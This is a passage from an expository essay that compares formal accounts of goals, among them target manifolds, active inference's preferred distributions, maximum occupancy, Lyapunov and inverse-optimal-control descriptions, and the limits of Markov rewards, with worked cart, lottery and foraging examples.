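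Martin and colleagues go further, producing the pattern with a controller that does not minimise a cost function for the task. Their model of a four-joint arm first generates a path for the hand and then converts it into commands for the joints. If noise rearranges the joints without moving the hand, the model updates its commands to match the new posture, so the arm has little tendency to return to the old one. At the end of one simulated movement, the variance along the manifold was 0.078 square radians, while the variance that changed how far the hand had travelled was 0.0073. When they replaced the updating with damping that resisted rearrangements of the joints, this difference essentially disappeared.

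The model reproduced the main features of pointing movements by three people, though its noise levels were adjusted by hand to get variation of the right size. It also involves some minimisation, because the formula that converts hand movements into joint movements gives the smallest joint accelerations that produce the required hand movement, much as the carts shared their correction equally. But the model includes no trade-off between accuracy and effort, so the pattern does not show that people make one.

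Mangalam and Stergiou (2026), in *Same geometry, different dynamics*, make the same point about the test itself, concluding that a high ratio fits optimal feedback control, spring-like muscles and purely passive mechanics equally well. They generated fluctuations in a simulated three-joint arm, with 200 runs of each kind. In one set, each error was unrelated to the one before. In another, errors tended to persist, with a correlation of 0.45 between successive moments along the manifold. The average ratios were 8.69 and 8.67. Because they put the fluctuations in directly and simulated no controller, their result shows a gap in the evidence but doesn't favour any of the three explanations.

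Changing the conditions may better distinguish the readings. A controller that minimises cost should adjust when the costs change, while fixed couplings would need time to relearn. Scholz and Schöner expected people on the narrow block to control their centre of mass more tightly, but found no clear increase. They suspected a deep-seated structure that only practice would alter. The result fits fixed couplings slightly better, although an optimal controller might also need practice to adjust to an unfamiliar block, and the sample was only nine people.

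De and Latash (2026), in *Stability of movement by a multi-element system*, ran an experiment much like the two carts. Thirteen adults pressed with two fingers of each hand, aiming for a total force of 15% of their maximum. At the start, the right hand supplied 25, 50 or 75% of that total. For the first five seconds, a screen showed the total and how it was divided between the hands. For the next 55 seconds, it showed both, only one or neither, and the participants tried to carry on as before.

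When people could see only the total, the division between their hands drifted further and more slowly than the total did, as the manifold account predicts. When they could see only the division, the pattern reversed and the total drifted more. De and Latash had expected the total to be more stable in every condition, because the instruction to keep it constant never changed. They conjecture that participants unconsciously redefined the task around whatever they could see. The instruction to keep a cursor on a target may also have made the division part of the goal from the start. Under either explanation, experimenters can't infer a person's target manifold from the instructions alone.

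The direction of the drift matters more for the choice between readings. When people could see only the total force, uneven divisions mostly drifted towards 50:50, whereas they should have drifted both ways if every division were equally good. People could have been minimising effort, since a 25:75 division takes 25% more effort than an equal one if effort is the sum of the squared forces. But De and Latash suggest a mechanical explanation, that equal forces reduce the turning effect on the body. An attractor at 50:50 would also produce the same drift. The result therefore counts against a perfectly flat manifold, but does not establish that people were minimising a quantity such as effort.

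### Flatworms with two heads

In regeneration, the target is the shape of a body. Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a complete body from a fragment. If someone cuts off the head and tail, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. Many arrangements of cells count as a normal worm, since healthy worms differ in size and constantly replace their cells. Regeneration leads to one of these arrangements from many different injuries. Nobody has shown that the arrangements form a smooth surface, so "target manifold" is an analogy here.

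In 2017, Michael Levin's group at Tufts University reported that they could change the outcome by soaking pieces cut from the middle of worms for about three days in octanol, which blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. About 25% of the pieces grew a head at each end. Nearly all the others grew into worms that looked normal.

After treatment with octanol, a quarter of the worm pieces grew two heads. The treatment had evidently changed the normal-looking worms too, in a way that showed only after another injury. When Levin's group cut these worms again in plain water, about 25% of the new pieces grew two heads. If the treatment had failed on them, they should have regrown normally. Worms that already had two heads went on regrowing two heads after later cuts.

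The researchers found no difference between the normal-looking treated worms and untreated ones in tissues, stem cell distribution, or the activity of the main genes that distinguish head from tail, but they did find a different pattern of voltages across the cell membranes. Altering those voltages could restore normal regeneration after later cuts. Levin interprets such results as evidence that the tissue stores a target shape, which an experimenter can rewrite without changing the genome.

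The worms clearly store something in the sense that a temporary treatment left a lasting physical difference that affects what grows after the next cut. The experiments do not establish the stronger claim that the tissue contains a representation of the finished body and compares its present shape with it, much as a thermostat compares the room temperature with its set point.

A sceptic can explain the two-headed worms without a stored target. The network of voltages and chemical signals in a worm may have several attractors, one leading to a normal body and another to two heads. Octanol would then have pushed the tissue from one basin of attraction into another. The outcome follows from how the cells affect one another, so no attractor has to contain a description of a head.

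The normal-looking worms complicate both accounts. If they stored a definite target of either one head or two, they should not regrow with one head after some cuts and two after others. They seem to store something closer to a one-in-four chance of a second head. The sceptic's account would need the network to have a third lasting state, from which small random differences decide the result each time. That is plausible, and Levin's group describes the voltage pattern as a switch with several stable states.

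A brief treatment produced a new outcome that was as persistent as the old one. This retargetability, which Flint proposed as a possible mark of agency, gives the stored-target account some support. But an ordinary light switch also has two persistent positions. The case for a stored target would be much stronger if researchers could set the voltages to specify many different body shapes in advance and the tissue then built each one after varied injuries, which requires far more than switching between one head and two.

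## The case for preferred distributions in active inference

With a target manifold, all outcomes on the manifold are equally good and all others are errors. Active inference instead gives each outcome a probability. For example, a fish might spend most of its life in water near 25 degrees, some of it at 23 or 27, and almost none at 30, and in active inference those proportions are the fish's goal.

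### From characteristic states to preferences

The neuroscientist Karl Friston bases active inference on the free energy principle, which starts from things that last. A living fish, for example, keeps returning to a small part of its state space. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, call the states in this part its characteristic states. These states form an attractor, and the fish keeps moving among them rather than settling at a single point as a marble does.

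The principle uses surprisal, −ln *P*(*o*), to measure how uncharacteristic an observation *o* is, where *P*(*o*) is the observation's long-run probability. A temperature the fish senses half the time has a surprisal of 0.69, and one it senses a thousandth of the time has a surprisal of 6.9. A fish that keeps its surprisal low stays among its characteristic states, so the theory treats *P*(*o*) as a description of what the fish prefers. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, notes that this accounts for action without separate concepts of goals, rewards or utilities.

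No brain could calculate surprisal exactly, because that would mean adding up every possible cause of each sensation. The theory therefore uses a quantity that is never smaller than surprisal, the variational free energy:

*F* = −ln *P*(*o*) + the gap between the agent's beliefs and ideal beliefs.

Ideal beliefs are the ones an agent would reach by reasoning perfectly from *o*. An agent can reduce *F* by improving its beliefs, which is perception, or by acting to get a less surprising observation.

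Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and AI alignment, gives an example in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview by Daniel Filan. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds can give up the expectation or pick up the cup. For some variables, giving up the expectation must be impossible. If people could get used to any body temperature by revising what they expected, they would freeze. According to Kulveit, evolution fixed certain expectations so that experience cannot change them. Without these fixed expectations, he thinks, an active inference system would mainly try to make its surroundings more predictable.

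However, a state can be characteristic of an organism without being preferred. Someone with chronic pain, for example, is in pain most days but does not want to be. A defender could reply that the relevant distribution belongs to the species, or contains only what evolution fixed. In practice, researchers who build these models usually specify the preferred distribution by hand, which takes as much judgement as choosing a utility function.

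### Risk and ambiguity

Planning concerns observations that haven't happened yet, so the agent scores each plan π by its expected free energy. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes it as

*G*(π) = *D*[*Q*(*o*|π) ‖ *P*(*o*)] + E *H*[*P*(*o*|*s*)],

and lower scores are better. The first term is risk. *Q*(*o*|π) is the distribution of observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between that prediction and the preferred distribution:

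*D*[*Q* ‖ *P*] = Σ *Q*(*o*) ln(*Q*(*o*)/*P*(*o*)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It becomes very large when an outcome is likely under the plan but nearly impossible under *P*.

Suppose the cart's preferred stopping positions form a bell curve centred on 5 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A plan that would produce exactly this spread of positions has a risk of 0. A plan with the same spread centred on 6 metres has a risk of 0.5. A plan that would stop the cart within about 10 centimetres of the 5-metre mark has a risk of 1.81, so the most precise plan ranks last. A designer who wants precision has to make the bell curve narrower.

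The second term, ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observations in the states *s* that the plan leads to. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A sensor that always reports the cart's position correctly adds nothing to the score, while a broken one that reports "left" or "right" at random adds ln 2, about 0.69. Other things being equal, the agent goes where its senses are reliable. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) compare this to a person who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight.

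Da Costa and colleagues measure risk over states of the world, whereas Kiefer's formula measures it over observations. This difference affects an objection that Filan put to Kulveit. If I predict that I will see a cup, and a picture of a cup is next to me, why not look at the picture? An agent with preferences over states has a reason not to, as long as it knows that the picture is not a cup.

Supporters regard curiosity as one of the theory's main advantages. Rearranged, and with some approximation, the formula becomes

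*G*(π) ≈ −E ln *P*(*o*) − expected information gain,

so an agent that minimises it looks for what it prefers and also for what would teach it something. Reinforcement learning researchers often add a bonus for exploring, but here the bonus is already part of the objective.

The usual demonstration is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, a punishment in the other and a cue at the bottom that shows which is which. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, shows that an agent maximising expected utility would check the cue, contrary to what some supporters of active inference have claimed. If the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered, guessing gives an even chance of 1 or −1, for an average of 0, while checking the cue first gives a certain 1. In another version the agent can correct a wrong guess, and both plans average 1. Only a risk-neutral agent is then indifferent,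 and a risk-averse one still checks the cue. Expected utility can therefore explain why an agent seeks information that will help with a later choice, but an active inference agent also values information that it may never use.

### A lottery that beats both its prizes

The two theories differ more sharply on a simple gamble. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives outcome A a probability of 0.7 and outcome B a probability of 0.3. It can have A for certain, B for certain, or a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. The agent can always tell which outcome has occurred, so ambiguity is zero and only risk counts. For comparison, an expected utility maximiser can use the logarithm of each outcome's preferred probability as its utility.

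| Option | Risk (lower is better) | Expected utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| B for certain | 1.20 | −1.20 |
| 70% A, 30% B | 0 | −0.61 |

The lottery has the lowest risk because it matches the preferred distribution exactly, but the utility maximiser takes A. Changing the utilities would not make it strictly prefer the lottery to both prizes, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its prizes and can never be higher than both. An agent with that strict preference violates the independence axiom.

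Kuhn splits risk into expected surprisal minus the entropy of the outcomes. The difference comes from the entropy term, which lowers risk when outcomes are more spread out. The lottery's expected surprisal is 0.61, worse than A's 0.36, but its entropy is also 0.61, so its risk is zero.

This seems reasonable if the numbers describe a diet. A family that likes rice on 70% of evenings and pasta on 30% would not be happy with rice every night. But the family could get that variety by planning the week, and a utility function over whole weeks could represent their preference for it. It is much less clear why someone who would rather have rice tonight should prefer a gamble that might produce pasta.

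The agent also won't necessarily create the lottery for itself. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues prove in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022) that the policy minimising expected free energy in their setting is deterministic. If an agent scores each action separately and is offered only A and B, it will choose A every time, because A's score of 0.36 is lower than B's 1.20. Its observations will therefore never match the distribution it is supposed to prefer.

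Many models avoid this by having the agent choose at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−*dG*), where *d* sets how strongly the agent favours the option with the better score. When *d* is 1, the agent chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, exactly as preferred. When *d* is 2, it chooses A about 84% of the time. So whether behaviour matches the preferences depends on *d*, which is not part of the preferences.

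### Goals as models of a wanted world

A preferred distribution can describe much more than two outcomes. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes thinking of a goal as the same kind of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Beliefs and goals then have the same form, so we can measure how far apart they are, whereas a utility of −4 does not give that distance on its own. If the cart's predicted position has the preferred spread but is centred on 1 metre, its divergence from the goal is 8. The divergence falls to 2 at 3 metres and 0 at 5 metres.

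Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function assigns a number to every possible world, typically based on a few simple features, such as how much people consume. A goal-model, such as an architect's idea of a great cathedral, includes how all the parts fit together, but it may not help the architect choose between a 40% chance of one flawed cathedral and a 60% chance of another. Ngo thinks that is often the wrong question, because great architects keep working towards one vision and refuse to compromise.

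Steering differs from selecting in the same way. A rocket locked on to a target checks and corrects its course without working out how bad it would be to miss by various distances in each direction. Ngo thinks a chief executive keeping a company on a steady upward path is doing something similar. A school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to steer towards it, and first has to compare plans by their chances of success. Ngo suggests that people make even this choice partly by steering, because they pick the plans that fit their idea of who they are, although the choice looks suited to expected utility.

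A reader asked in the discussion where these identities come from. The reply was that they fit earlier identities, in a chain that ultimately goes back to what the brain's chemistry rewarded. On this account, the goal originates in reward, though the person may no longer be pursuing reward.

Another reader compared goal-models to decision transformers, programs that learn to predict what happens in records of games. To play, the program predicts what a player who eventually wins would do next, and takes that action. It plays fairly well without a utility function, but it does not reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win, because what winners tended to do is not always what caused them to win. A goal-model can have the same fault if the agent chooses actions only by predicting what it would see in a world where it succeeds.

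Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and says he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is. He is also unsatisfied with defining one by the observations it predicts, which he compares to defining a parliament by the laws it produces and leaving out the bargaining. His examples make a good case that people often work from a detailed picture of success, but they don't show how someone with two such pictures, and only enough money for one, should choose between them.

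### Keeping the future open

Rubén Moreno-Bote and his colleagues go further and remove the preferences. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to do as many different things and reach as many different states as it can over the long run. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define the value of a state as

*V* = E Σ γᵗ [α*H*(actions) + β*H*(next states)],

where γ is a discount and the weights α and β set how much variety in actions and in their results counts.

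Suppose an agent is rewarded only for variety in its actions, with a discount of 0.9 per step. A cart that could always choose freely among three accelerations would collect ln 3, or 1.1, at each step, for a total of about 11. A wrecked cart can only do nothing, so its value is 0. The agent therefore avoids the ends of the track, although its reward includes no penalty for crashing. It can still crash, because the best policy gives every action some probability, which rises exponentially with the value of what follows. If one of the three accelerations would wreck the cart and the other two would keep its value near 11, the agent takes the fatal one about once in 40,000 times, whereas a controller that follows Aubin's regulation map never takes it.

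Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in simulations. In one, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. They compared it with a mouse that was rewarded for each step it stayed alive and took enough random actions to have the same average lifespan. The rewarded mouse mostly used one route, and up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. In another simulation, a cart had to keep a pole within 36 degrees of upright. The rewarded cart held the pole nearly still, whereas the occupancy-maximising one swung it from side to side.

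*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared the two theories directly. Its agents lived on a grid of 25 squares with food in two opposite corners. Moving used energy, the food came and went, and an agent could tell whether a corner had food only by going there. The active inference agent preferred all living states equally and gave death a low probability.

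The active inference agent usually settled near one food source. Lowering *d* made its choices more random, so it explored more but died sooner. At a setting where both agents had similar lifespans and equally random choices, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. The occupancy agent also wandered when well fed and headed straight for food when hungry.

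This is not strong evidence against preferred distributions in general. The active inference agent had no preference for one corner over the rest of the grid. It stayed near food largely because only the food squares gave informative observations, so the ambiguity term drew it there. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect such an agent to explore more widely in a world with something to learn in many places.

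The occupancy principle also has more preferences in practice than it appears to have. Kiefer argues that it contains a hidden survival constraint, because the modeller decides that death leaves only one action. An occupancy agent also prefers rooms with more available actions, so a designer could make a room more attractive by listing the same movement there under two names. If β is above zero, the agent can be drawn to places where its actions have random effects, although Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that more far-sighted agents spent less time in them.

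### Is expected free energy really free energy?

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) shows that a common justification for expected free energy does not work. Writers on active inference have often argued that if organisms minimise free energy now, they should also plan to minimise it later. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for beliefs that move far from what the agent believed before. Extending this penalty to future observations gives an objective that discourages learning, so an agent that minimised it would pursue what it prefers while exploring as little as possible. To get the standard formula from this objective, one has to subtract the expected information gain, which means that the agent's curiosity is added to the principle and does not follow from it.

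Removing the credit for information gain changes the agent's choice in the lottery example. Before the draw, the agent expects to gain 0.61 in information by learning which prize it has won. Without that credit, the lottery's score rises from 0 to 0.61, while A's stays at 0.36. A now has the lower score, so the agent chooses it, as the utility maximiser does.

Kenny finds a different problem with the standard derivation. It relies on two approximations that together imply that observations carry no information about the state of the world, so there would be no information to gain. When he calculates expected free energy without these approximations, it equals a plain divergence between prediction and preference plus the entropy of the predicted observations. This sum also gives 0.61 for the lottery.

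Neither critique rejects preferred distributions. Kenny recommends minimising the plain divergence, and Millidge and colleagues propose a divergence between the whole predicted future and the whole desired one. The lottery scores 0 on both, so it is again the best option. Matching a distribution therefore remains a possible objective, but it needs a justification that doesn't depend on free energy.

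Supporters have offered other derivations. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) uses a theorem that recovers the standard formula from ordinary free energy if the agent's model also includes suitable "epistemic priors", which make informative plans more probable from the start. This shows that the formula is consistent with the rest of the theory, but someone still has to choose priors that favour curiosity. Da Costa and colleagues start from physics and assume that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment determines what the agent does. Their result covers any behaviour that meets their assumptions, which makes it harder to say what behaviour would prove the theory wrong.

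### A principle for anything that lasts

The same worry applies to the free energy principle as a whole. Like viability theory, it seems to cover a candle flame, which also has characteristic states because it keeps to a narrow range of shapes and temperatures. If a system's preferred states are just the ones it keeps returning to, it necessarily pursues them for as long as it lasts. Friston and colleagues themselves call the principle a "somewhat tautological description" of self-organisation.

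They defend the description as useful. Kenny compares the free energy principle's aims to those of Hamilton's principle in physics, which does not predict how anything moves until someone specifies the forces. Likewise, the free energy principle predicts nothing about a fish until someone specifies what the fish prefers and how it thinks the world works. A specific model can then be wrong, as the model of the two food sources would be if real animals in that situation kept travelling between them. This defence is fair, but it means that a successful model is evidence for the preferences and beliefs it assumes, and only weak evidence for the principle.

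A good fit also doesn't reveal a mechanism. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that a system's surprisal can equal its minimised free energy even if the system carries out no Bayesian inference.

Other critics think the principle covers too little. Friston's argument requires a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. Once we know the blanket's state, knowing more about the surroundings does not help us predict the system's internal state. For an animal, the blanket is roughly its senses and muscles. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that three of the six steps in one version of the argument do not hold under that version's blanket conditions. The critique accepts that later versions make a different proposal, which it does not refute.

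*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examined some of the simplest systems to which the principle might apply, and found that its conditions held only when perception and action were symmetrical in a way that is highly unusual for living things. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) adds that X-rays and gravity reach neurons directly, without passing through the senses, so the assumptions can hold only approximately for a real brain.

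*One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies to critics who argued that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. It accepts that the free energy principle would not apply to such systems but denies that they are common, because the chance of finding a blanket approaches 1 as a system gains more variables. If that is right, nearly every large system would have a blanket, which answers the objection that the principle covers too few systems. But it also strengthens the objection that the principle covers too many, since having a blanket would do little to distinguish a fish from a flame.

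## Can each description be rewritten as another?

Mathematicians have proved that some of the five descriptions can always be translated into others. But a translation can reproduce a system's behaviour while adding preferences that were not in the original description or dropping trade-offs that were. The existence of a translation therefore does not settle whether all five are different notations for the same thing, as they might be if the free energy principle fits a flame as well as a fish.

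### From attractors to falling numbers

We proved that the cart settles at 5 metres by finding a Lyapunov function, the energy, that never rises. The method works only if we can find such a function, so mathematicians asked whether one exists for every system that settles. By the end of the 1950s, they had largely shown that one does for systems described by ordinary differential equations, as Kellett recounts in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015). The function can also be smooth and defined on the whole basin of attraction, according to *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data* (2016).

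For a linear system, such as the cart near the middle of its track, we can calculate one. Let *y* = *x* − 5 be the cart's position relative to the midpoint, so that the spring-and-damper law is *a* = −*y* − 1.414*v*. We first choose how fast the function should fall, then solve for it. If it has to fall at the rate *y*² + *v*², one solution is

*V*₁ = 1.414*y*² + *yv* + 0.707*v*².

If it has to fall at the rate *y*² + 9*v*², we get

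*V*₂ = 4.243*y*² + *yv* + 3.536*v*².

Both functions fall until the cart is at rest at the midpoint, but they rank states differently. For a cart at rest 40 centimetres from the midpoint, *V*₁ is 0.23 and *V*₂ is 0.68. For a cart passing the midpoint at 0.5 metres per second, *V*₁ is 0.18 and *V*₂ is 0.88. If lower values meant preferred states, the moving cart would be preferred under *V*₁ and the resting cart under *V*₂. The cart's motion gives no reason to choose either function over the other.

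In 1978 Charles Conley proved a theorem that also covers systems with several attractors, or with none that is a single point. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) explains it for any continuous flow on a compact state space, roughly one that is closed and bounded. Every such flow has a function that stays constant along recurrent paths and strictly falls along all others. A state is recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps.

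The construction starts with an attractor and its "complementary repeller", the set of states whose paths never approach that attractor. For any state, we divide its distance from the attractor by the sum of its distances from the attractor and the repeller. This ratio is 0 on the attractor and 1 on the repeller, but it can rise for a while in between, as the cart's distance from the midpoint does when the cart overshoots. We therefore replace the ratio with the highest value it will reach from now on, which never rises. This maximum can still stay level for a while, so we average it over the whole future, giving the near future more weight. The average strictly falls on every path from the repeller to the attractor. Adding up these averages for all the attractors, with shrinking weights, gives a single function for the whole system.

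Conley's function never rises, so it must be constant on a cycle, because if it fell it could not return to its starting value. It therefore contains no information about the direction of motion around a cycle, such as that of the cart that races between the ends of its track for ever.

Small jumps can also hide a direction. For example, if points move clockwise round a circle but stand still on one arc, a series of small jumps can carry a point across that arc. Every point is then recurrent, and Conley's function is constant everywhere. If we keep the total length of the jumps small, a point can no longer cross the arc, and some function decreases wherever the points move. Whether a system has a preferred direction can therefore depend on how much outside disturbance we allow.

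A Lyapunov function describes only how the state changes under the law the controller actually follows. Even where it decreases, it is not a utility function for the controller, because a utility function would have to rank the accelerations that the controller could have chosen but did not.

We could try to get a ranking by supposing that the controller makes the function fall as fast as possible. When a cart is at 4.6 metres and moving right at 0.1 metres per second, the real law accelerates it to the right at about 0.26 metres per second squared. The fastest fall in *V*₁ would require the controller to accelerate fully to the right, while the fastest fall in *V*₂ would require it to brake fully.

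### From a control law back to a cost

A better candidate for the controller's utility function is the negative of a quantity that its law minimises. For the spring-and-damper law, one such quantity is the integral of *y*² + *a*² over time, which gives equal weight to the squares of distance from the midpoint and effort.

To prove this, let

*W* = √2*y*² + 2*yv* + √2*v*².

Because d*y*/d*t* = *v* and d*v*/d*t* = *a*, this changes at the rate

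d*W*/d*t* = 2√2*yv* + 2*v*² + 2*ya* + 2√2*va*.

Adding *y*² + *a*² produces a perfect square:

*y*² + *a*² + d*W*/d*t* = (*a* + *y* + √2*v*)².

Integrating both sides over a whole run gives

∫(*y*² + *a*²) d*t* = *W*(start) − *W*(end) + ∫(*a* + *y* + √2*v*)² d*t*.

Any run with a finite cost must eventually bring the cart to rest at the midpoint, where *W* is 0. The total cost is therefore the starting value of *W* plus an integral that cannot be negative. The starting value is fixed, but the controller can make the integral zero by always choosing *a* = −*y* − √2*v*. Since √2 is about 1.414, this is the spring-and-damper law, and any other law has a higher cost. From rest at 4 metres, the lowest possible cost is 1.41. Reducing the damping from 1.414 to 1 raises it to 1.5.

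Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, had posed this problem in reverse, starting from a policy and looking for the criteria that would make it optimal. A year later Rudolf Kalman studied the question for linear systems. For the cart, suppose the controller follows *a* = −*ky* − *dv*, with stiffness *k* and damping *d*. We look for a quadratic cost that gives position, speed and effort weights of zero or more, with no terms that multiply effort by position or speed. If we let *W* = *kdy*² + 2*kyv* + *dv*², the same steps as before give

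*k*²*y*² + (*d*² − 2*k*)*v*² + *a*² + d*W*/d*t* = (*a* + *ky* + *dv*)².

The law therefore minimises the integral of *k*²*y*² + (*d*² − 2*k*)*v*² + *a*² if the weight on speed is not negative. The lowest cost in such problems is always a quadratic function of the state, so we can check every candidate cost by matching coefficients. Adding a term in *yv* would change *W*, but the weight on *v*² would still have to be *d*² − 2*k*, so such a cost exists only if *d*² is at least 2*k*.

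With stiffness 1 and damping 1.414, the weight on speed is zero, which gives the cost we started with. With damping 2, the law minimises *y*² + 2*v*² + *a*². With damping 1, the weight would have to be −1, which would reward speed, so the law is not optimal for any cost of the kind Kalman considered. A cart with this damping is still stable. It has Lyapunov functions and the same attractor at 5 metres, though from a start at 4 metres it overshoots by about 16 centimetres, compared with 4 centimetres at damping 1.414.

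If the cart's controller is a steel spring and an oil-filled damper, we can raise the damping from 1 to 1.414 by using thicker oil. A cost function then fits the cart's behaviour, but the oil adds nothing inside the cart that represents the cost. It would therefore be odd to conclude that only the better-damped cart has a goal.

We could also make the control law for the cart with damping 1 optimal by allowing other costs. The expression (*a* + *y* + *v*)² is zero when the controller follows this law and positive otherwise, so the law minimises it. We can construct a cost in the same way for any law, including one that drives the cart off the track. Whether a law is optimal is therefore informative only if we restrict the costs we accept.

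### From regions to penalties

An allowed region can be rewritten as a score more faithfully than an attractor can. Suppose the cart loses 1 point if it runs off the track and otherwise scores nothing. The best total it can achieve is 0 from inside the viability kernel and −1 from anywhere else. Calculating these totals backwards, one step at a time, repeats Saint-Pierre's algorithm, because each pass gives −1 to the states that the algorithm would remove. Every policy that follows the regulation map scores 0, so the penalty leaves the controller the same choices as the region did.

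If the cart instead earned a point for every second on the track, the reward would favour braking even when a crash was unavoidable. A cart at 9 metres moving at 2 metres per second stays on the track for about 0.59 seconds if it brakes and 0.5 seconds if it coasts. The viability description ranks neither option above the other, because both end in a crash.

Engineers usually want a controller to perform a task as well as survive, so they often subtract a large penalty for failure from the task reward. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show in *Safe Value Functions* that, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty makes every optimal controller stay in the viability kernel and perform the task as well as any safe controller could. Larger penalties preserve both properties.

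The cart shows why the penalty can be finite. Suppose it earns between 0 and 1 point per second for some task, and that points a time *t* seconds in the future count e^(−*t*/10) as much as points now. A cart that leaves the kernel stays on the track for at most about 4.5 seconds. In that time it can earn at most 3.6 discounted points, and the crash penalty still counts for at least 64% of its full value. A penalty of 5.7 points is therefore enough to make leaving the kernel worse than staying, and a penalty of 1,000 would lead to the same behaviour.

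This result holds only if the controller can avoid failure with certainty. When faulty brakes could destroy the cart on either run, the best choice depended on the size of the penalty, so someone had to decide how bad a crash would be.

The other two descriptions also have natural translations. Squared distance from a target manifold can serve as a cost, just as Todorov and Jordan's costs produced manifolds. For preferred distributions, we can turn a utility function *u* into a distribution by making *P*(*o*) proportional to e^(β*u*(*o*)), where β sets how sharply the distribution favours better outcomes. If the agent can always tell which outcome has occurred, it then scores a plan by

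−βE[*u*] − (entropy of the outcomes) + a constant,

with lower scores better. This ranks certain outcomes exactly as *u* does, but the entropy term also favours mixtures. If outcome A has utility 1 and outcome B has utility 0, the ideal lottery at β = 1 gives A a 73% chance. At β = 5 the chance is 99.3%. The distribution matcher approaches a utility maximiser as β grows, but for any finite β it still prefers some lottery to both prizes.

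### Goals that resist a scalar reward

The same preference for a mixture can arise from a limit on risk. Hamidi and Deacon consider an animal that has to gather food while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose foraging in the open yields 10 units of food with a 2% risk, foraging under cover yields 2 units with no risk, and the limit is 1%. Always foraging in the open would exceed the limit. If the animal flips a coin to decide, it gathers 6 units on average at a risk of exactly 1%, which is the most food any policy can yield within the limit.

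This breaks the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, should not reverse the preference between them. The animal prefers cover to the open, because the open exceeds its budget. But when each is mixed equally with cover, the preference reverses, and the animal prefers an even chance of cover or the open to certain cover.

It also breaks continuity. The coin flip is better than cover, and cover is better than the open, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin flip and the open that is exactly as good as cover. But giving the open any extra probability pushes the risk above 1% and makes the mixture unacceptable. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent such a goal.

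The closest substitute is to subtract a penalty for risk from the food gained, but no penalty makes the coin flip the only optimal policy. At 4 units of food per percentage point of risk, the open is worth 10 − 8 = 2 units, the same as cover, so every policy is optimal, including the coin flip. At a penalty of 3.9 the animal should always go into the open, and at 4.1 it should never do so.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that Markov rewards also fail for some tasks that involve no risk. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. For a version with the cart, suppose it passes a marker at 2 metres and another at 8 metres, showing a red or green light at each. Its task is to show two different colours. A Markov reward depends only on the present marker and colour,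 so the total for red then green is the reward for red at the first marker plus the reward for green at the second. Now add the totals for the two acceptable policies:

(red, green) + (green, red) = (red, red) + (green, green).

Both sides contain each of the four rewards once, so they are equal whatever the rewards are. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both beat the unacceptable ones.

For other tasks, a reward can put every acceptable policy above the unacceptable ones, but it also ranks the acceptable policies against each other. If the cart only has to show red at least once, a reward of one point for each red light puts the three acceptable policies above the one that shows only green, but it also makes two reds better than one. No Markov reward can value the three acceptable policies equally and still put them above the fourth.

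This explains why viability was easier to translate. The regulation map lists the permitted actions for each state separately, and any combination of permitted actions is safe, so a reward can penalise each forbidden action separately. In the two-colour task, by contrast, whether green is permitted at the second marker depends on what the cart showed at the first.

Adding a record of the first colour to the state solves the problem, just as adding a record did in the earlier task of touching both marks. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel's group repairs a counterexample similarly, by constructing a richer state. But if the state recorded the full history, a learner would rarely see the same situation twice, because with two colours the number of possible histories doubles at each marker. The two-colour task needs only one extra bit, but a designer has to know which bit to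 include.

A richer state still can't express the risk budget as stated, because the budget limits a probability across possible runs, and a record of one run doesn't include the chance that a coin could have landed differently. We could instead have the animal keep a tally of the risks it has taken, and limit that tally. With a limit of 2 percentage points over two days, it could forage in the open on one day and under cover on the other, without flipping a coin. The limit on the tally is an ordinary allowed region, which a penalty can enforce. Although this changes the goal, it seems a reasonable replacement in practice.

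Another counterexample from Abel and colleagues involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both produce the same rewards, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues reject a preference between such policies because they lead to identical histories, which is reasonable if we care only about what happens. But an attractor description also includes what the system would do if a disturbance pushed it into a state it would never reach by itself. To represent the difference between the two policies with rewards, we would have to include such disturbances in the environment.

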